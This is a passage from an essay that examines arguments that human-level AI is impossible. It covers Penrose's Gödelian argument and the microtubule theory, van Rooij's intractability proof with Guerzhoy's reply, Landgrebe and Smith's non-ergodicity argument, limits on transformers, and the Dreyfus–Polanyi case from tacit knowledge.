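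3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just established that sentence using only F and my supposition, which is all that F′ contains.
5. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture my reasoning, and neither does any other formal system.

Chalmers blames the contradiction on the mathematician's certainty that her own reasoning is sound. Adapting a result of the logician Martin Löb, he shows that this certainty leads to a contradiction whether or not she is a computer. She considers the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". If she believed it, she would notice that she did but also believe that she did not, so she would be inconsistent. Since she is certain that she is consistent, she concludes that she does not believe the sentence, and therefore that it is true. She now believes it, so she has contradicted herself. Chalmers concludes that people's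 reasoning may be sound, but they cannot be certain that it is.

Penrose replied that the paradox disappears if the beliefs in question concern only whether particular Turing machines will run for ever, because "I do not believe this sentence" is not about that. He imagines a being that affirms every true statement of the form "this Turing machine never halts" and no false ones. It could not be a computer, but it could be privately certain of its own reliability without contradicting itself.

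This partly answers the objection by showing that a non-computable being could trust itself completely on a restricted subject, but Penrose still has to show that people are entitled to the same trust. Someone who works through his argument can avoid the contradiction by giving up either the supposition that a formal system captures her reasoning or her certainty that her reasoning is sound. Frege's experience is a reason to give up the certainty.

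Penrose considers mistakes like Frege's irrelevant, because mathematicians can correct them by an ideal standard of proof. He asks how people could approach such a standard, which he takes to be non-computable, if they were only computers. But a simple program can approach a non-computable standard. It labels every Turing machine on a list as running for ever, then runs them all and changes the label of any that halts. Each machine's label is eventually correct and stays correct, although there is no general method for determining when this has happened.

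### Physics that no computer can simulate

Penrose thinks that the physical brain produces the mind, so if human understanding is non-computable, some physical process in the brain must be non-computable too. He therefore denies that a computer could even properly simulate a conscious person's behaviour, whereas Searle accepted that it could. Known physics offers no obvious candidate for such a non-computable process. Deutsch's quantum computer computes the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine, and random events in the brain would add noise without producing insight.

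Penrose looks instead to a gap in present theory. Quantum theory allows a particle to be in a *superposition*, a combination of states, such as being in two places at once. When someone measures its position, they find it in only one place, and physicists disagree about how this "collapse" happens, or whether it does. Penrose proposes that gravity causes it. On his account, a superposition of two arrangements of matter lasts roughly ħ/E, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is an energy that measures how much the gravitational fields of the two arrangements differ. Large superpositions therefore collapse sooner than small ones. He also conjectures that the outcome is neither random nor computable, but in 1996 he acknowledged that the theory he needed had "yet to be discovered".

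Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the process occurs in *microtubules*, hollow tubes of the protein tubulin that help cells keep their shape and move materials around. Under their theory, *orchestrated objective reduction*, superpositions form in the microtubules of nerve cells, and their coordinated collapse produces moments of consciousness. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* (2025) proposes that anaesthetics bind to oily regions of tubulin, where the theory places the quantum effects.

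### Tests of the microtubule theory

Contact with surrounding molecules soon destroys a superposition's quantum character, a process called *decoherence*. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that this would take about 10⁻¹³ seconds in a microtubule, whereas a nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second. Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had assumed a superposition whose parts were tens of nanometres apart, while the theory requires a separation of about 10⁻¹⁵ metres, roughly the width of an atomic nucleus. They estimated between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is at least a hundred million times longer than Tegmark's figure but at most about a tenth of the length of a nerve impulse. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, side with the reply and think superpositions might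 last long enough to influence nerve cells.

Experimenters have since reported quantum effects in microtubules at room temperature. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (2026) cites an experiment in which energy typically travelled 6.6 nanometres through tubulin. The distance fell to 5.6 nanometres with the anaesthetic etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane. A microtubule is about 25 nanometres wide, so these results fall far short of a quantum state spanning many nerve cells, which Khan and colleagues think the theory needs to explain unified perception.

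Khan and colleagues, in Michael Wiest's laboratory at Wellesley College, tested whether microtubules play any part in anaesthesia. They repeatedly gave eight male rats isoflurane and timed how long each took to stop righting itself when turned on its back. After three to six sessions they injected each rat with epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and continued the sessions for up to 22 days. The people taking the measurements did not know which injections contained the drug. After receiving it, the rats took on average 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds, *p* = 0.0016), with seven of the eight taking longer than before.

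The main weakness is that all the sessions with the drug came after all those without it, so the rats may simply have grown used to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that this could account for at most 40 seconds, and some of their calculations suggested no such effect. But four rats that had not received the drug also slowed by 69 seconds over about 70 days. When the researchers left out eight outlying measurements, the confidence interval for the main result fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, almost all of it below their 40-second allowance. A group of rats given only dummy injections on the same schedule would have helped to separate the two explanations.

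*Conscious active inference II* (2025), from the same laboratory, reports that a mouse study confirmed that drugs acting on microtubules interact with isoflurane. The review *Quantum theories of consciousness* (2026) calls the rat result initial support and cites a broad replication. Microtubules may well be involved in anaesthesia.

Even if anaesthetics act on microtubules, that would not make the brain non-computable. Microtubules carry supplies inside nerve cells, so a gas that binds to them could disrupt signalling by ordinary chemistry, and Khan and colleagues accept that their result may be consistent with such an explanation. Even if later experiments showed that quantum effects were responsible, those effects could obey standard quantum theory, which a Turing machine can simulate, though slowly. Penrose accepts that physicists could learn that nature is non-computable only indirectly,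 from a theory that had passed other tests. Until someone has a non-computable theory of quantum collapse that makes testable predictions, no experiment on anaesthesia can support such a theory.

### Machine proofs and mathematical insight

The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 do not, strictly speaking, refute Penrose. His argument concerns truths that cannot be proved in whatever formal system the machine uses, so it is compatible with a computer's proving any particular theorem. Even a simple program can eventually find a proof of every theorem of a given formal system, however difficult, by going through every possible string of symbols in order of length and checking which ones are valid proofs.

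Such a program would take far too long, however, because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings that are a thousand symbols long. A program that finds long proofs in a reasonable time has to be good at guessing which steps are worth trying. In 1990 Penrose suggested that people's unconscious minds may produce ideas but that conscious judgement picks out the valuable ones, and he held that this judgement is not algorithmic. Each difficult proof that a computer finds weakens that claim, because a computable process has done the selecting. Computation is still enough to exercise this judgement even if, as a critic may object, the computer learned it from proofs that people wrote.

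In 1990 Penrose also guessed that no algorithmic computer would properly pass Turing's test, at least in the foreseeable future. In 1996 he wrote that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could manage the "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue" he had invented for a fictional robot mathematician. He also wrote that sensitive enough questioning would usually expose a machine without understanding. LLMs now converse fluently about mathematics, including Gödel's theorem. Penrose's defenders can say that the questioning has not yet been sensitive enough, but they would need to specify what kind of questioning would be.

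An LLM can accept the axioms of Peano arithmetic, conclude that the system is consistent, and infer that the system's Gödel sentence is true, a step that Lucas thought only a mind could take. Lucas would answer that the LLM cannot do this for the formal system that corresponds to its own program, but nobody has shown that people could do it for the formal system that corresponds to their own minds, if there is one.

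## Arguments that human-level cognition cannot be learned or modelled

Penrose denied that any computer program could do what a mathematician's brain does. Other critics grant that such a program may exist but deny that anyone could obtain it. One version of their argument comes from complexity theory, which studies how fast the computing resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Another comes from statistics and concerns processes whose past is a poor guide to their future.

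### Dr Ingenia's problem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that nobody can feasibly create human-like or human-level cognition by machine learning. They accept that thinking can be regarded as a kind of computation, but dispute that AGI is therefore inevitable and close.

The thought experiment concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under better conditions than any real engineer. She may use any present or future learning method free of charge. Her data pair situations with things a person might do in them, without errors or bias. She is also guaranteed that some program small enough to fit in her computer's memory behaves as people do. She only has to find a program that comes close to that behaviour.

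To make this precise, van Rooij and colleagues write each situation *s* as a string of *n* zeros and ones. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B_s* is the set of those that a person might display in situation *s*. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 50 of them would be human-like, a program that picks at random succeeds 5 per cent of the time. Dr Ingenia needs a program *A*, no longer than *K* symbols, that does slightly better than this on situations drawn at random from human life:

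Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B_s*] ≥ |*B_s*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The margin ε(*n*) can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink faster than 1/*n^d* for some fixed *d*. If *d* is 2 and *n* is 1,000, a success rate of 5.0001 per cent is enough. Her method may also fail on most attempts, provided its chance of success also shrinks no faster than 1 over some fixed power of *n*. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem *AI-by-Learning*.

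### What makes a problem intractable

Complexity theorists call a method efficient if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. For an input of size *n* = 1,000, a method that takes *n*² steps needs a million, while one that takes 2*ⁿ* steps needs about 10³⁰¹, which no computer will ever complete. The class P contains the problems that some efficient method can solve, and the class NP contains those whose solutions can be checked efficiently, whether or not they can be found efficiently. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives the example of sudoku, where filling in a grid may take many attempts but checking a finished one is simple.

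A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient method for solving it would provide an efficient method for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that no such method exists, but nobody has proved this. The usual way to show that a new problem is NP-hard is a *reduction*, which shows that an efficient method for the new problem could be used to efficiently solve a problem already known to be NP-hard.

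### The reduction

The old problem in this case is *Perfect-vs-Chance*, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. A solver receives examples from some source, each a string of *n* bits labelled 0 or 1, and must decide which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. In the first, an efficient program of at most a given size *k* predicts every label correctly. In the second, no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin, meaning that none has a success rate above 1/2 + 1/2^(*n^c*), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1/2 and *n* is 10,000, the excess over 1/2 is about 10⁻³⁰.

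The two cases are very different, but they can be hard to tell apart, because a short program can produce labels that look completely random to anyone who does not know the program.

Suppose now that Dr Ingenia has an efficient method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. She treats each string as a "situation" and each label as a "behaviour". There are two behaviours and one of them is correct, so chance level is one half.
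2. She runs her method several times on the examples, with *K* equal to *k*. Each run gives her a candidate program.
3. She tests each candidate on fresh examples and keeps the best one.
4. If it does noticeably better than one half, she answers "perfect". Otherwise she answers "chance".

If a perfect program exists, her method will very probably find a program that beats chance, because finding such programs is what it does. If no program beats chance, there is none for it to find. The test in step 3 is cheap. A program that is right 60 per cent of the time will get about 6,000 of 10,000 fresh examples right, whereas guessing gets about 5,000 and hardly ever more than 5,200. So Dr Ingenia would have an efficient method for Perfect-vs-Chance, which is supposed to be impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that she cannot have an efficient method for AI-by-Learning, and call this the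 Ingenia Theorem. (Because her procedure relies on random samples, the conclusion also assumes that randomness does not make NP problems easy.)

They conclude from this that any AI people build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations, and that anyone who finds it very human-like has not tested it critically enough. They argue that building language, perception and reasoning separately would not help, because anyone who could efficiently build and join the parts could efficiently build the whole.

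### Arbitrary patterns and human ones

The reduction has a problem in its first step, where Dr Ingenia treats the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. The strings and labels may come from almost any source and need not resemble anything a person would do. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves call Perfect-vs-Chance "a somewhat unnatural problem" with no special connection to human cognition. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof fails for this reason. A method that learned well from human behaviour might fail on the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there would be no contradiction.

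The theorem therefore shows that for every efficient learning method, there is some source of examples on which it fails. The claim about AI requires every efficient method to fail on the same source, human behaviour. The first statement does not imply the second, just as every lock can have a key that opens it even though each key fails to open some locks.

Guerzhoy also points out that the proof does not depend on the behaviour being human. If "human behaviour" were replaced with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection of pictures sorted into categories, the same proof would show that nobody can train a program to label them, but a neural network was already doing this well in 2012. The proof would also apply to judging whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which is certainly learnable.

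Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that a learner can use. Chess players' moves obey the rules of chess, and people seldom write strings of random letters. A class of problems can have easy cases even if it is hard in general, so a proof of general hardness does not prove that a given case is hard. The *satisfiability* problem, for instance, is to mark each statement in a list true or false so that every condition in a second list holds. It is NP-hard in general but easy if no condition mentions more than two statements.

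Some functions probably cannot be learned from examples. A *cryptographic hash function* scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently work backwards from the output, and someone who saw only inputs and outputs would have little hope of predicting the next output. Theorists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are unlearnable, so van Rooij and colleagues needed to show that human behaviour is unlearnable too.

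The proof uses only sources that an efficient process could generate, and Iris van Rooij, the first author, has suggested that this restriction matters. Human minds would be such sources if thinking is tractable. Guerzhoy replies that the restriction excludes too little, because an efficient program can also print gibberish that no person would write.

A better defence would start from another claim in the paper, that people with pen and paper can in principle compute any computable function. Human behaviour would then include working out hash functions by hand, and a program that matched people in every situation would have to match them in this one. Guerzhoy doubts this defence. Learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps that people write down, and the task may become unnatural if the data omit them. Nobody could learn to predict the messages of someone who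 encrypts them with a secret random key, but this would not be an interesting fact about intelligence. Besides, people learn hash functions by being told the rule, not from examples of inputs and outputs, and a machine could be told the rule too.

A further difficulty is that LLMs appear to meet the theorem's low standard already. Almost no random string of letters is an acceptable reply to "What time does the library open?", so chance level in conversation is close to zero, and LLMs usually give replies that a person might give. The standard is an average over situations drawn from human life, so a model can meet it even if psychologists can find clever questions on which it behaves quite unlike a person. Van Rooij and colleagues would answer that such performance cannot scale up to situations of real-world complexity. But a proof of NP-hardness only describes how the required computation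 grows in the worst case as situations become more complex. It does not establish how much computation is needed at the complexity people actually face, so even if Guerzhoy were wrong, the proof could not show what engineers will be unable to build in the next few decades.

None of this proves that human cognition is learnable. Every learning method has *inductive biases*, built-in preferences for some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for example, check every part of a picture for the same features, which works well for photographs because a cat looks much the same wherever it appears. Guerzhoy grants that people may never find suitable biases for learning human-level cognition, but he sees no proof that such biases don't exist. Such a proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

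Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger argument against the claim that AGI is inevitable. They say this claim would require an efficient procedure for producing AGI and a proof that it works. Nobody has either, though an engineer can reasonably expect to succeed without them.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. If producing creatures with human-level language is an intractable problem, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth, since a physical process here did produce them. The observation selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom describe makes the second possibility coherent, but Guerzhoy finds it harder to believe than the first. His argument counts against the view that no physical process can produce human-level minds with a reasonable amount of resources. It is weaker against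 the claim about learning from data, because evolution did not work from records of human behaviour.

### When one history differs from the average

*Why machines will still not rule the world* reaches a similar conclusion without complexity theory. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems, and that the most important property of such systems is that they are *non-ergodic*.

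A process is *ergodic* if the long-run average over one history equals the average over all possible histories. Someone who rolls a fair die for years will get an average close to 3.5, and so will a large crowd whose members each roll a die once. Watching one player for long enough is therefore as informative as watching the crowd. The mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that, for ergodic systems,

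lim (1/*n*) × [*f*(*x*) + *f*(*Tx*) + … + *f*(*Tⁿ⁻¹x*)] = E[*f*] as *n* grows without limit.

Here *x* is the system's starting state, *T* is the rule that moves it forward one step, *f* is any measured quantity, and E[*f*] is the average of *f* over all states, weighted by their probabilities. The equation holds for almost every starting state, provided the states do not divide into separate regions, each with nonzero probability, that the system never leaves.

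To see how a process can fail this condition, imagine a bag with a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin. A player takes one without looking and tosses it forever. Over many players, half of all tosses are heads, but each player sees only heads or only tails.

Landgrebe and Smith take a less obvious example from the physicist Ole Peters. A player repeatedly bets all her money on a fair coin. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The mean of the two multipliers is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, so she loses about 5 per cent of her wealth each round.

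If she starts with £100, there are four equally likely results after two rounds: £225, £90, £90 and £36. The mean is £110.25, yet three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, players who each started with £100 would have a mean of about £13,150, but half of them would have about 52 pence or less. Only about one in a hundred would have as much as the mean, because a few extremely lucky players raise it so much. Anyone who judged the bet by the average over all players would expect to get rich and would very probably be ruined.

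### From the gamble to a claim about training

Landgrebe and Smith argue from non-ergodicity to the limits of machine learning in roughly these steps:

1. Training makes a model's average error on a set of examples small. This average is (1/*n*) × Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*), where *f*(*xᵢ*) is the model's output for example *i*, *yᵢ* is the desired output, and ℓ measures how far apart they are.
2. This average is a reliable estimate of the model's future error only if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples.
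3. Human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so future cases will not come from the same distribution.
4. A small error in training therefore provides no guarantee of good performance later.
5. So nobody can adequately sample the behaviour that human intelligence generates, and no machine trained on such samples will have general intelligence.

The third step describes *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it later encounters. A self-driving car trained in California has this problem when it first encounters snow. But distribution shift differs from non-ergodicity. Wealth in Peters's gamble is non-ergodic even though the multipliers never change. Someone who watches a few hundred rounds can learn the multipliers and how often each occurs, then calculate both the mean and the median. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble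 is a simple case and say that real complex systems lack such recurrent patterns. The gamble therefore illustrates non-ergodicity but is not evidence that human behaviour is unlearnable.

Distribution shift can also occur in an ergodic process. If a town's weather repeats the same cycle forever, a forecasting program trained only on January data will still forecast poorly in July. Landgrebe and Smith could leave ergodicity out of their argument and point out that people keep inventing words, tools and institutions, so the future contains things that no record of the past contains. This is true, and it is enough to support the fourth step.

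The fifth step does not follow from the fourth, because the absence of a guarantee does not make success impossible. Suppose two programs learn to add from examples with numbers of up to three digits, and neither makes a mistake on them. One has memorised all million sums, while the other has learned to carry digits. On ten-digit numbers, the first program fails and the second succeeds. Both had zero training error, so that alone could not guarantee success on longer numbers, but the second program succeeded because it had learned a method that works for numbers of any length.

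Whether human life contains enough regularities of this kind is a factual question. Guerzhoy says that the success of learning from experience in general depends on what the universe is like. Anyone who claims that such learning must fail therefore needs evidence about the universe, which the mathematics of ergodicity cannot provide.

A theoretical result also counts against the fifth step. *Solomonoff induction* is an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that might be producing the observations. It initially gives shorter programs more weight, then shifts weight towards those that predict well, and averages their predictions. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), it completely solves the problem of learning from observation if computing power is infinite. The process need not be ergodic, but a program must be able to calculate its probabilities.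 In the bag example, the method would need only a few tosses to become almost certain which coin the player had. No real computer can carry out the method, so it is not a practical way to build AI. But Landgrebe and Smith grant that a complex system's behaviour is computable once its equations are known, so non-ergodicity by itself cannot make it unlearnable. The obstacle must be the amount of computing power or data required.

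Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will be unable to cope with sequences of tokens (words or parts of words) that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is false. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, so no training set could contain more than a minute fraction of them. Almost any long conversation includes sequences that are new to the model, and LLMs usually cope with them. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean a deeper kind of novelty, but they would have to specify it before anyone could test the prediction.

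### Whether brains respond without preparation

People also learn from a limited past. A woman who has always lived in a small village can move to a big city and learn to deal with escalators, landlords and unfriendly strangers. If finite experience could never prepare a learner for a changing world, she would cope no better than a machine.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", which is what they mean by intelligence. If "preparation" means practice in the very situation a person faces, they are right that people often manage without it, but a program that adds ten-digit numbers after seeing only short ones also responds without preparation. If they mean any relevant learning at all, their claim is false of people. The woman from the village already knows how to walk, talk, bargain and ask for help, and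 she inherited a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. A newborn would not manage in her place. Adults also often respond badly to really unfamiliar situations, which is why pilots practise emergencies in simulators.

As materialists, they accept that the brain is a physical system with a finite history, and they also hold that it responds well to a non-ergodic world. They therefore need to explain why a machine cannot do so in the same way. Their answer is that nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of the brain or of the behaviour it produces. But the argument from training data was supposed to support that conclusion, so assuming it in reply to the comparison with brains begs the question.

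Landgrebe and Smith's case then depends, like their reply to the simulation argument, on the view that models of complex systems can only be partial. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) replies that this shows at most a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques, since they have not proved that no other kind of theory is possible. It adds that a perfect model may be unnecessary and even unhelpful. Landgrebe and Smith count all organisms and all inanimate nature as complex systems, so air flowing over a wing is one. Engineers cannot predict the path of every swirl of air, but their partial models are good enough to build aeroplanes that fly. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that thinking, unlike flying, requires the whole system to work, and they note that drugs and diseases that disturb only part of the brain's functioning can impair thought. But this is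 evidence about how brains are organised, and it does not show that a system organised differently would be equally fragile.

A machine could also keep learning while in use, as people do, instead of learning everything from a fixed record of human behaviour. It would still meet surprises, but human-level intelligence only requires it to recover from them about as well as people do.

### Limits on particular designs

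Mathematicians have proved limits on what some AI designs can do, but these limits are specific to those designs. The classic example is the single-layer *perceptron*, an early neural network that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed in 1969. In its simplest form, it has two switches as inputs and gives them weights *a* and *b*. It adds up the weights of the switches that are on and outputs "yes" if the total is greater than a threshold *t*. It can never learn to output "yes" exactly when one switch is on and the other is off. Outputting "yes" for each switch alone requires *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*, and outputting "no" when both are off requires *t* to be at least 0. So *a* + *b* is more than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, and the perceptron wrongly outputs "yes" when both switches are on.

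Training cannot overcome the limit this proof establishes, but adding a layer can. One unit in the new layer activates when at least one switch is on, and another activates when both are on. The output unit then outputs "yes" if the first is active and the second is not.

Guerzhoy gives a similar example from language. An *n-gram model* predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words. It cannot add two whole numbers of arbitrary length, because when the numbers are long enough, the digits it needs are not among those preceding words. Critics who call LLMs "stochastic parrots" often compare them with n-gram models, but this proof does not apply to LLMs, which work differently.

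Most LLMs are *transformers*, which produce text one token at a time. To choose each token, a transformer passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all the positions in the text at the same time. This makes training fast, but it limits how many operations can follow one another in a single pass, however long the text is.

In 2023 the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a circuit of fixed depth and manageable size can compute anything that a transformer computes in one pass, provided the transformer's arithmetic becomes only slightly more precise as the input gets longer. The circuit is built from gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. Theorists believe, but have not proved, that no such circuit can work out the final order of five cups in a row from a list of instructions for rearranging them, for lists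 of every length. If they are right, no fixed-depth transformer of this kind can reliably do so in one pass, however well its developers train it.

A person would solve the problem by updating the order after each instruction. A transformer can do the same if it is allowed to write down intermediate steps, as LLMs do when they "reason" before they answer. It writes the order after each instruction and reads it back before handling the next, so each pass has to make only one small change. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that a suitable transformer can solve the cups problem if the number of written steps can grow in proportion to the length of the input. If the number can grow as any fixed power of that length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve efficiently.

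If the theorists' conjecture is true, the limit holds for a single pass, but it does not apply to the same network when it can write out intermediate steps, or to machines in general. The results with written steps, like the universal approximation theorem, do not show that training will find suitable weights. Guerzhoy sorted prominent sceptical arguments about language models by whether they imply that human-level language is uncomputable, intractable, unlearnable from a feasible amount of data, beyond what the network can represent, or not a matter of computation at all. He found that surprisingly many imply that it is unlearnable. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, argues that human-level language requires an internal model of how the world works, which language models lack. Large enough networks can probably represent such a model, so on Guerzhoy's reading the dispute is about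 whether they can learn one from text alone. Even if they cannot, a network that also learned from video, or from moving a robot's arms, might succeed.

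## Arguments from bodies, tacit knowledge and living organisms

Other critics doubt that video and robot arms would be enough. They think people reason as they do because they are living creatures with bodies, needs and a place in a community, and that a machine without these will lack some human abilities however much data it learns from. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an early case for this view in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which has chapters on the body, orderly behaviour without rules, and human needs.

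### Skill without rules

Dreyfus (2002) bases his case on how people acquire skills. *Intelligence without representation* follows a learner driver through five stages. At first she obeys rules, such as changing to second gear at ten miles an hour. She then learns from examples what a straining engine sounds like, because a description could not convey it. Soon she notices more than she can attend to, so she chooses a plan and ignores whatever is irrelevant to it. With more practice she sees at once that she is taking a wet bend too fast, but she still has to decide whether to brake. An expert slows down by the right amount without having to decide. Chess players go through the same stages. A beginner adds up the values of the pieces, whereas a grandmaster can play almost as well as usual at five to ten seconds a move, which leaves little time for analysis.

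Hubert's brother Stuart helped him turn this into a criticism of AI. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, see no reason to think that rules play any part in expert performance. This would explain the disappointing results of *expert systems*, programs that applied rules that engineers had drawn from interviews with specialists. A specialist can still recall the rules she once learned, but acting on them makes her halting and clumsy again.

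A column in Communications of the ACM quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We know more than we can tell." One of Polanyi's examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall steers into the fall, and for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the turn she needs is inversely proportional to the square of her speed, so at twice the speed, a turn a quarter as sharp will do. Few cyclists know this formula, and learning it would not help them stay upright. But a robot bicycle could use it, so even when people cannot state how they do something, there may still be a rule that works.

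### Learning what nobody can state

A machine can learn a skill without anyone finding the rule behind it. Suppose an experienced tea buyer accepts some samples and rejects others but cannot say why. An engineer could measure a few thousand samples with instruments, record the buyer's verdict on each, and train a neural network to predict the verdicts from the measurements. If the network does well on new samples, it can do the same job as her judgement, although she never described how she decides. Another of Polanyi's examples of tacit knowledge was recognising a familiar face, and phones now recognise their owners' faces. A skill that people cannot state as rules may therefore still be learned from examples. The tea network would fail, however, if the measurements left out something the buyer was reacting to, such as how nervous the seller looked.

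Dreyfus and Dreyfus recognised in 1992 that networks could learn skills without rules, but they still worried about how networks would generalise. Any two situations are alike in countless ways, so a network may pick up on a likeness that no person would notice. They retell what they call a legend, in which the army trained a network to spot tanks hidden among trees. It worked on pictures held back from training but failed on a new set. The original pictures with tanks were from a sunny day and those without were from a cloudy day, and the network had learned to detect shadows.

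They concluded that a network must share the brain's size, architecture, initial connections and socialisation to generalise as people do. The legend supports a weaker conclusion. If the army had photographed both tanks and empty woods in both kinds of weather, shadows would not have distinguished them, and the network would have had to use another clue. More varied examples rule out many wrong clues, though not all, without making the network any more like a brain.

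The brothers also warned that networks trained on the same cases can respond completely differently to new ones. Networks that are good at their task cannot differ this much, because two networks that each label 95 per cent of new photographs correctly must agree on at least 90 per cent of them. As a remedy, the brothers proposed teaching a network as people teach a novice, with rules first and experience afterwards. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given the rules of the game but no advice about how to play well. It beat one of the best existing programs, which was already far stronger than any person.

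### Denning's representation problem

In *Turing's Mistake*, the computer scientist Peter Denning (2027) applies the argument from tacit knowledge to LLMs. The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five kinds of tacit knowledge that he thinks elude machine learning: common sense, everyday dealings with other people and the environment, feelings and perceptions, skills of performance, and social and historical culture.

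Denning calls his reason the *representation problem*. A computer can work only on data and instructions in a physical form that it can process. Nobody can put tacit knowledge into such a form, because nobody can express it in words or even say what to measure in the body to reveal it. Denning points to Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, yet it did not give expert systems the common sense they lacked.

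Cyc is good evidence that people cannot write common sense down as a list of facts, but it is not evidence about what machines can learn through training. The tea buyer's verdicts are easy to encode even though her reasons are not, and a network trained on those verdicts develops weights that nobody wrote. Denning himself expects neural networks to develop a "machine tacit knowledge" that people cannot understand. If so, the representation problem does not stop machines from having tacit knowledge. Denning can still argue that machines' tacit knowledge will always differ from people's, but he would then need evidence about particular abilities.

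The column in Communications of the ACM makes a narrower argument about data. LLMs infer only from recorded text, and people cannot write down what they are unaware of knowing, so LLMs are unlikely to infer it. But writing can reflect knowledge without describing it. Most English speakers write "a big red balloon" and not "a red big balloon" without being able to state the rule for ordering adjectives, and their writing contains plenty of evidence of the rule. Text contains much less evidence of how hard a violinist presses her bow, which is a reason to expect chatbots to learn little about playing the violin, but a robot could learn from measurements of bow pressure or from its own practice.

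Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that LLMs can acquire tacit knowledge in a sense the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. Roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule if a single internal mechanism produces all the behaviour that fits the rule. A program that had memorised every sum separately would not tacitly know how to add, but one that carried digits would. Davies thought neural networks could not meet his conditions, but Budding argues that certain features of LLMs do meet them. Davies's sense is narrower than Polanyi's and does not require a body.

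Some tacit knowledge exists mainly in conversation. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes how gravitational-wave physicists decided to ignore a paper they regarded as fringe science. They relied largely on what they had picked up by talking to one another in a closed group of experts, whereas LLMs gather their data differently. If Collins and Thorne are right, an LLM might take seriously a paper that every specialist ignores. But this is a problem of access, and a machine that sat in on the physicists' meetings for years would not have it, unless listening and joining in were still not enough.

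### Knowing what matters

Common sense includes knowing what to ignore. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the *frame problem*, which arises for programs that reason in logic. The programmer must specify what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Painting a chair, for example, changes its colour but not its position or the time of the next train. With 1,000 facts and 100 actions, the programmer might need nearly 100,000 statements about what stays the same.

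Philosophers widened this into the problem of how anyone picks out the few facts that matter. Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon that carries the battery, without considering that the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers then build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions. It is still proving irrelevant facts, such as that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, when the bomb explodes. A third robot, built to ignore irrelevant effects, stays outside the room because it is still going through thousands of effects to decide which to ignore.

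*What active inference still can't do* says researchers generally accept that nobody has fully explained how people solve this problem. A machine might still be able to solve it, since people do so without such an explanation. LLMs already cope with many everyday cases. If someone tells an LLM that her car won't start and she must be at a wedding in half an hour, it will probably suggest a taxi before explaining how to test the battery.

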